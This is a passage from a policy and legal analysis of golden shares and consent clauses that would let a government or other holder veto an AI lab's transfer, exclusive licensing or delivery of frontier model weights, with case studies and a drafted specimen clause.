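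US Steel's share also shows how a veto can apply without a transfer of ownership. In September 2025 the company reversed a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick warned that the government would use its rights under the share. US Steel would still have owned the plant and had planned to keep paying its workers.

| Special share | Exclusive license that shuts out the owner | Non-exclusive license |
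|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce | Possibly, if it covers a material part of the group or the nuclear business | Probably not |
| QinetiQ | No automatic consent, but the government can veto it on security grounds | The same |
| Thales | Probably not, unless it involves the listed assets | No |
| Engie | Probably, for the listed assets, as a transfer of their operation | Probably not |
| US Steel | Only if it leads to a listed result, such as moving production abroad | The same |

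QinetiQ's share is the only one of the five that clearly covers a non-exclusive license as such. It does so by giving the government wide discretion, which investors may dislike and which can conflict with EU law. France's special share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine included a right to oppose transfers of important subsidiaries. In 2002 the EU's highest court found that the share unjustifiably restricted the movement of capital, because the rules gave investors no precise criteria for when the state would object.

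Italy's government also used to hold special powers through terms in the charters of privatized companies. *Golden Power* (Zaottini, 2023) explains that the European Commission and the EU court objected, and that in 2012 Italy replaced these terms with the general decree it later used against Robox. The decree widened the government's powers, because it applies to any company with a strategic asset, not only to those with special terms in their charters. It could therefore reach Robox, which was far too small for any government to have considered taking a special share in it.

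### TikTok's licensed algorithm

With TikTok's US business, American politicians feared that the licensor would keep too much, whereas the governments that blocked the Manchester and Robox licenses feared that the licensee would gain too much.

In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to divest the app's US operations or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The divestiture had to end Chinese control and rule out any "operational relationship" between the US business and ByteDance, including "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". That algorithm, the app's most valuable technology, chooses which videos each user sees.

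ByteDance needed Beijing's approval to sell or license TikTok's recommendation algorithm. China had added personalized recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in 2020, and its rules on technology exports cover licenses as well as transfers of ownership. In September 2025 Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said that the framework between the US and China included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property. Later that month President Trump signed an order finding that the planned deal met the requirements of the US divestiture law.

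The deal closed on January 22, 2026. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced these main terms:

- **Ownership.** Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1%.
- **Algorithm.** The joint venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on US users' data, and Oracle secures it in its US cloud.
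- **Content and data.** The joint venture protects US users' data and decides on content moderation.
- **Business kept by TikTok's global group.** Its US entities continue to manage e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and the connections between the American app and the rest of the world.

The announcement did not specify the reported license's length or price, the grounds on which ByteDance could end it, or whether ByteDance would supply later versions of the algorithm.

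On these terms the joint venture has day-to-day control of the algorithm. It has a working copy that it can retrain and that runs on Oracle's servers. If the security arrangements work as described, ByteDance's ownership of the algorithm does not let it change what American users see. The Trump administration's approval depends on this view, because a license could not satisfy a law against Chinese control if owning a licensed algorithm always meant controlling it.

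John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned in September 2025 that a license could leave the new joint venture reliant on ByteDance. His objection is strongest if the joint venture needs ByteDance's engineers or future versions of the algorithm to keep the app competitive. An owner can influence a licensee by withholding improvements. A right to end the license would give ByteDance more influence, because the joint venture would have to replace the algorithm or negotiate. Retraining the algorithm does not remove that dependence, since the retrained copy may still use ByteDance's code and design.

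The president's finding is weak legal authority for other licenses because he had wide discretion under the law and had repeatedly delayed its enforcement to keep the app running. But if the joint venture controls the algorithm because it can run and retrain its own copy, then a partner with the same freedom over a frontier lab's weights controls its copy too, and the lab cannot answer a control veto by saying it still holds title. If ByteDance instead keeps real influence, it does so through updates, technical help and any right to end the license. A lab that claims to have kept control of delivered weights should therefore have to show that it has those powers and that its partner could not manage without the lab.

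## Writing a disposal clause that covers model licenses

Under the government's special share, Halden, the invented lab, may not "sell or transfer" its weights without consent. That wording might cover Halden's exclusive license, but it would almost certainly miss non-exclusive deliveries of the weights to five partners. A better clause would treat a deal as a disposal if it stops the lab from dealing with others, which reduces the lab's value, or if it gives someone else a copy of the weights, which weakens the lab's control over them.

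### Recent proposals for government stakes

American proposals for public ownership of AI companies have mostly focused on how much the government would own. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company, from AI developers to chipmakers. OpenAI has offered the government a stake, which R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* puts at 5%. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work the Sanders bill draws on, want large AI companies to pay a tax in shares that carry limited governance rights.

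Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks such rights are too weak. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), he calls for a golden share in the leading AI firms, like the one in US Steel, that would give the government regulatory control. He doesn't list the decisions the share should cover, and that list would determine whether the government could stop a license.

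Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues for separating revenue from control. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, but this does not seem to have made the companies greener, and dependence on their profits has held back Norway's climate policy. A special share with no economic value avoids that conflict, because its holder earns nothing by approving a profitable but dangerous license.

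### A specimen clause

These terms could go into a charter, a special share or an investment contract. The Holder is whoever has the right of consent, and the Group is the lab (the Company) and its wholly owned subsidiaries.

1. The Company must have the Holder's written consent before anyone in the Group makes a Disposal of a Core Asset. Any agreement to make a Disposal must depend on that consent, and the Group must deliver nothing until the Holder gives it.
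2. Core Assets are the weights of every Covered Model, the code that trains it, and confidential methods that would materially help another developer build a comparable model. Their value in the accounts is irrelevant.
3. A Covered Model is any present or future model of the Group, released or not, that took more than 10^25 operations to train, counting every stage, or that scores at least as high on the Agreed Tests as the Company's best model did a year earlier. The clause stops covering a model once openly available models match it on those tests.
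4. A Disposal is any of the following, whatever the contract calls it:
   - *Transfer*: transferring ownership of a Core Asset, or letting a company that holds one leave the Group.
   - *Exclusivity*: granting an exclusive or sole license, or promising not to license or supply others, if all such commitments in force together cover an unreleased Covered Model or markets that produce at least 10% of the Group's model revenue.
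   - *Delivery*: giving anyone outside the Group, including the public, a copy of a Core Asset, the ability to copy or modify one outside the Company's control, or permission to train a competing model on a Covered Model's answers.
   - *Option*: giving anyone the right to require any of these later.
   - *Change*: amending, renewing or waiving a term so that a Disposal covers more assets, uses or users, lasts longer, or brings the Company materially less money.
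5. All agreements with one partner, and with companies that directly or indirectly control it, belong to it or share its owner, count as one agreement.
6. Delivery does not include:
   - ordinary customer access to a model that the Company runs, including fine-tuning through the Company's own service
   - hosting on another company's machines, if only the Company can decrypt, change or stop the model and an independent tester has confirmed this
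   - copies for testers and contractors who work only for the Company and keep nothing
   - research papers that contain neither weights nor training code
7. Every license that involves a Delivery must forbid the partner to pass the asset on without the Holder's consent. If control of the partner changes, its rights must stop until the Holder consents.
8. The Holder must decide within 30 days of receiving the full terms, and give reasons. It may refuse only if the price is unfair to the Company or if it reasonably considers the recipient unsafe. It may not demand anything unrelated in return. If it misses the deadline, it has consented, except to a Delivery, which an arbitrator then decides.
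9. Agreements listed in the Schedule continue. The Company needs consent for any Change to them, and for any Delivery that they do not already oblige it to make.

### Defining the core asset

The second paragraph does not use book value because a lab's own models may account for almost none of its recorded assets. If a Holder wants a minimum size, spending is a better basis for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, classifies developers partly by what they have spent on AI development over three years, whether they recorded it as an expense or an asset.

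The same bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training scale is convenient for a contract because the lab can calculate it from its own records. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The company has proposed since June starting regulation of large developers at 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The specimen uses 10^25.

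A compute threshold will also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (8 × log₂10). A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then need only 10^25. Officials could not lower the bill's threshold to match, because the bill only lets them raise it.

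Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool but warns against relying on it alone to set limits, because reinforcement learning does not affect it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

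A clause therefore needs to test a model's capability as well as its training scale. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* likewise uses both training volume and capability to decide which models should face mandatory review before release. A capability test matters most for distilled models, which can be cheap to train but close in capability to the model they were distilled from.

The passing score has to change over time, because a score that only the best model reaches this year may be ordinary in two years. The Center for American Progress describes the models in the Trump administration's voluntary framework as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that standard, a lab that fell slightly behind its rivals could escape a veto. The specimen clause compares each model with the lab's own best model from a year earlier, so it covers the lab's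 most capable work unless open models have caught up. The lab shouldn't run these tests alone, since it would benefit from a low score.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview before release. The threshold in a consent clause has to be disclosed to the lab, because the lab must know before it signs a license whether the license needs approval.

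The clause should also stop covering a model eventually, because a veto over a model achieves little once anyone can download an equally good one. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it tested whether the larger one would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most evaluations at least one existing open model came close to matching the larger model, even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it for harm. The specimen uses a similar comparison to determine when a model is no longer covered.

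A charter could drop thresholds and cover every model the lab trains. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models, and a charter already applies to one developer. Covering every model would be simpler and harder to evade, but the lab would then need consent to share even a small speech recognition model.

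Research know-how belongs in the definition because a partner with the methods can build its own successor models. Labs also treat this know-how as valuable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

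A clause that includes know-how also covers deals that don't look like licenses. Microsoft's right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI would probably count as a Delivery, because those employees could bring back methods that would help Microsoft build its own models. The exemption for contractors would not apply to them. The boundary of this category will still be vague, since experts could disagree about whether a method gives "material" help.

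### Defining a disposal

The specimen sets a minimum size for Exclusivity but none for Delivery. A lab that gives up a small market loses little and can often buy the exclusivity back. But one copy of the weights can be enough for someone to run the model permanently, however small the fee.

The minimum for Exclusivity applies to the combined total of commitments to all partners. Suppose Halden earns 6% of its model revenue from banking, 5% from medicine and 4% from law. It can grant one partner exclusive rights in banking without consent. Exclusive rights for a second partner in medicine would bring the total to 11%, so that license needs consent, and so does the one in law. The specimen makes an exception for unreleased models, because they have no revenue to count.

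Adding up agreements with one partner is meant to catch a transfer split across several contracts. A lab could place encrypted weights on a partner's servers under a hosting contract, then hand over the decryption keys six months later under a support contract. The first contract alone is exempt and the second might look like routine maintenance, but together they give the partner the model. Companies can also split a deal among subsidiaries. The House bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which read literally could leave out a direct parent, so the specimen also covers direct control.

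The lab needs the Holder's consent when it grants an option. If the lab asked for consent only when the partner exercised the option, the Holder could refuse only by making the lab break its contract with the partner.

The specimen broadly exempts ordinary customers. The House bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That definition suits safety rules, but in a disposal clause it would subject every API customer to a veto. A draft statute by Dean Ball is more useful here because it separates running a model for users from offering its weights for download and from distributing it on devices. The specimen exempts running a model for users and treats the other two as Deliveries if the model is above the thresholds.

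The House bill also excludes access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model. In a consent clause, that wording could exempt a major partner that receives the weights to develop them further. The specimen therefore exempts only people who work for the lab and keep nothing.

### Consent before delivery

OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that after releasing open weights it could neither add protections nor "revoke access". A private partner is easier to sue than the public, but a lawsuit can't guarantee that every copy is gone, so the Holder has to be able to refuse before the weights are delivered.

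Writing the Holder's veto only into the lab's charter is risky, because the partner has not agreed to the charter. A court might hesitate to take a license away from a company that paid for it without knowing about the veto. If the license itself is conditional on the Holder's consent, the partner knows that it has no rights until the Holder gives it.

The Holder should also keep a record of who has the weights, not just who owns them. A non-exclusive license doesn't change the owner, so it wouldn't show up in a record of ownership. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 2023 federal order, since revoked, required reports on both "ownership and possession" of the weights of certain powerful models.

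A partner's ownership can also change after the Holder has approved the partner. Suppose the Holder lets Halden deliver its model weights to a trusted cloud company, and two years later an investor the Holder distrusts buys all the company's shares. The same company still holds the license, so an ordinary ban on assigning it may not apply. The specimen instead suspends the partner's rights until the Holder has considered the new owner.

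Suspension doesn't remove the weights from machines that the new owner controls. The license should therefore require notice before the sale closes and let the lab require the partner to delete its copies by then. Some partners will resist. A company as large as Microsoft would be reluctant to let OpenAI's foundation complicate a sale of Microsoft itself, even though the clause could only suspend the license, not block the sale. Such a partner might accept a narrower term covering only buyers from listed countries or direct competitors of the lab.

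### Eight deals under the clause

| Deal | Does the lab need consent? |
|---|---|
| A customer uses the model through an interface on standard terms | No |
| A partner receives the weights under a sole license until 2032 | Yes, for both Exclusivity and Delivery |
| The same license becomes non-exclusive | Yes if it is a new license; an amendment needs consent only if it also widens the license or materially reduces what the lab earns |
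| A partner gets exclusive rights in one field, without the weights | Only if exclusive commitments reach 10% of model revenue or cover an unreleased model |
| A cloud company hosts encrypted weights | No, while only the lab can decrypt, change or stop the model |
| The lab releases the weights to the public | Yes, if the model is above the thresholds |
| The lab promises a partner not to license anyone else, but grants no license | On the same conditions as exclusive rights in one field |
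| An amendment adds future models to a license that includes the weights | Yes |

The interface contract is harder to classify if the customer negotiates permission to train a competing model on the model's answers. Under the specimen clause, that permission is a Delivery even though the customer never receives the weights.

The sole license and the amendment adding future models resemble Microsoft's terms from October 2025, and both clearly need consent. The third case is harder to judge because the April 2026 amendment let OpenAI license others again, which a Holder concerned with value would welcome, but also changed what each company pays the other. The companies have not published the figures that would show whether OpenAI ended up with materially less money. The specimen clause requires the lab to work this out, because otherwise the lab could win consent at a high price and lower the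 price a month later.

Exclusive rights in one field are hard to judge because the field's current revenue may not predict its future revenue. If drug discovery brings in 1% of Halden's model revenue now, Halden could grant exclusive rights in that field for 20 years without consent, even if it later became Halden's largest market. A Holder worried about this could require consent for any exclusivity lasting more than three years.

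It can be similarly unclear whether the clause covers a bare promise. OpenAI's former promise to offer API access only through Azure would probably have counted, since it stopped other cloud companies from distributing the models, though OpenAI could argue that customers anywhere could still buy access. Its commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services would not count, because it doesn't limit who gets OpenAI's models.

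A lawyer can't tell from the contract whether encrypted hosting will keep the weights sealed from the host. The host owns the building and the machines, and may eventually find a flaw in the system that protects the weights. The specimen requires an independent test at the start, and a cautious Holder would ask for further tests whenever the hardware or software changed. The exemption ends if the host gains the power to decrypt the weights, even for repairs.

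### Open-weight release as a disposal

Many people would not call an open-weight release a disposal, because the lab sells nothing, chooses no partner and can keep using the model. OpenAI remained the licensor when it released its two open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify them. Under every test based on exclusivity, an open release gives away less than a sole license.

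In terms of control, publishing a model's weights is the largest disposal a lab can make. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that once weights are public, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". Publication also ends the weights' trade secret protection. The specimen clause therefore includes the public as a possible recipient of a Delivery.

If a government in the United States refused consent to an open release, the lab could object that the refusal suppressed speech in violation of the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines proposals to license AI models, concludes that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. If that is right, a veto over releasing weights has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, and a better one than a veto over publishing methods. The specimen exempts research papers partly for this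 reason. The exemption lets a lab publish a valuable method without consent, but its commercial interest should usually deter it. A private foundation would not face this objection, because the First Amendment restricts the government.

### Objections to a broad clause

The exemption for customer access removes nearly all of a lab's contracts from the clause, and few partners receive frontier weights. A lab might still reasonably complain that the clause covers too many deals, because broad definitions attract unnecessary paperwork. Almost half of the transactions that companies notified to Italy's government in 2025 fell outside its decree. The burden would fall mainly on a lab that sells through several clouds and wants to install its models in new data centers every month. The Holder could give standing consent for installations at any site of an approved host that meets an agreed security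 standard.

The effect on funding is a more serious objection. Satya Nadella testified in May 2026 that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, as Piedmont Exedra reports. If a veto makes access uncertain, a partner may offer less money or none.

The size of the reduction depends on when the partner learns whether the Holder consents. Suppose the partner expects an 80% chance of consent and must first spend an amount *C* that it will lose if the Holder refuses. To break even on average, it needs a completed deal to be worth *C* ÷ 0.8. If *C* is $50 million in legal and technical work, the deal must be worth $62.5 million, which is $12.5 million more than if consent were certain. If *C* is a $5 billion data center that the partner has already built and can use for nothing else, the deal must be worth $6.25 billion. The partner avoids most of this added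 cost if the Holder consents early, and once for both the investment and the license.

Microsoft's history also suggests that partners will accept limits. It committed $13 billion while a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and the license excluded AGI. But Microsoft kept pressing for more, and in 2025 it won rights to models developed after AGI. A lab that badly needs money for chips will find it hard to refuse such a request, and a Holder that blocks one should expect the lab to grow more slowly. The veto will cause some deals to fail, including a few that would have been good for everyone.

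The Holder could also abuse its power. R Street, a free-market think tank, cites the Trump administration's use of its US Steel share to keep an Illinois plant open, and the French government's conduct at Renault. In 2015, France spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker from 15% to almost 20% so that it could defeat a proposal to keep one vote per share. R Street fears that a government with a similar hold on an AI company would influence what the company's models tell people.

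Renault is weak evidence against a consent clause, because France used ordinary shares, which carry a vote on almost anything shareholders decide. The specimen gives the Holder no say over model answers, prices or staff. US Steel is a better comparison, since its golden share covers a fixed list of decisions. Even a short list leaves room for political interference if it includes decisions that politicians want to influence.

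The specimen tries to limit hold-ups with a deadline, written reasons and a ban on unrelated demands. These should work fairly well against a foundation or an investor, which an arbitrator can hold to the contract. They would work less well against a government that also buys the lab's services and controls its exports, because officials could make an unrelated demand privately and give an acceptable reason in writing. A lab offering a special share to a government might therefore insist that a separate body, with its own directors and no role in buying AI, decides whether to consent.

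If the Holder wants a deal that the lab's managers oppose, it cannot use its veto to make the lab sign. A government that wants a model to reach a particular hospital or ally therefore needs some other power.

### Licenses that already exist

A new clause can't cancel rights that a partner has already bought. Microsoft's license runs through 2032, and OpenAI would breach it by refusing to deliver a promised model, even if it had adopted the specimen. The ninth paragraph therefore leaves existing agreements in force. A Holder that arrived in 2027 might be unable to object while Microsoft received models for five more years.

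The Holder would probably get a say over some terms sooner than that. Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their arrangement at least five times since 2019, and the specimen clause requires consent for any change that adds models, extends the end date or widens who can use them. The lab also has to list its existing licenses in the Schedule, so the Holder would learn details that Microsoft and OpenAI have never announced, such as whether Microsoft can sublicense the models. The lab has a reason to be thorough, because the clause doesn't protect any agreement missing from the list.

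A government might prefer to impose a consent right by statute and apply it to existing licenses too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that taking half of a company's stock would likely violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A consent right over future deals would take much less. A law that cancelled Microsoft's license would be closer to the taking Somin describes, and Microsoft would certainly seek compensation.

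The US government obtained its share in US Steel by agreement, as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The government could ask for a similar share when an AI lab needs its approval or money. The best time to ask is before the lab signs its first large license, because the new Holder has less to protect with each partner that already has the weights.
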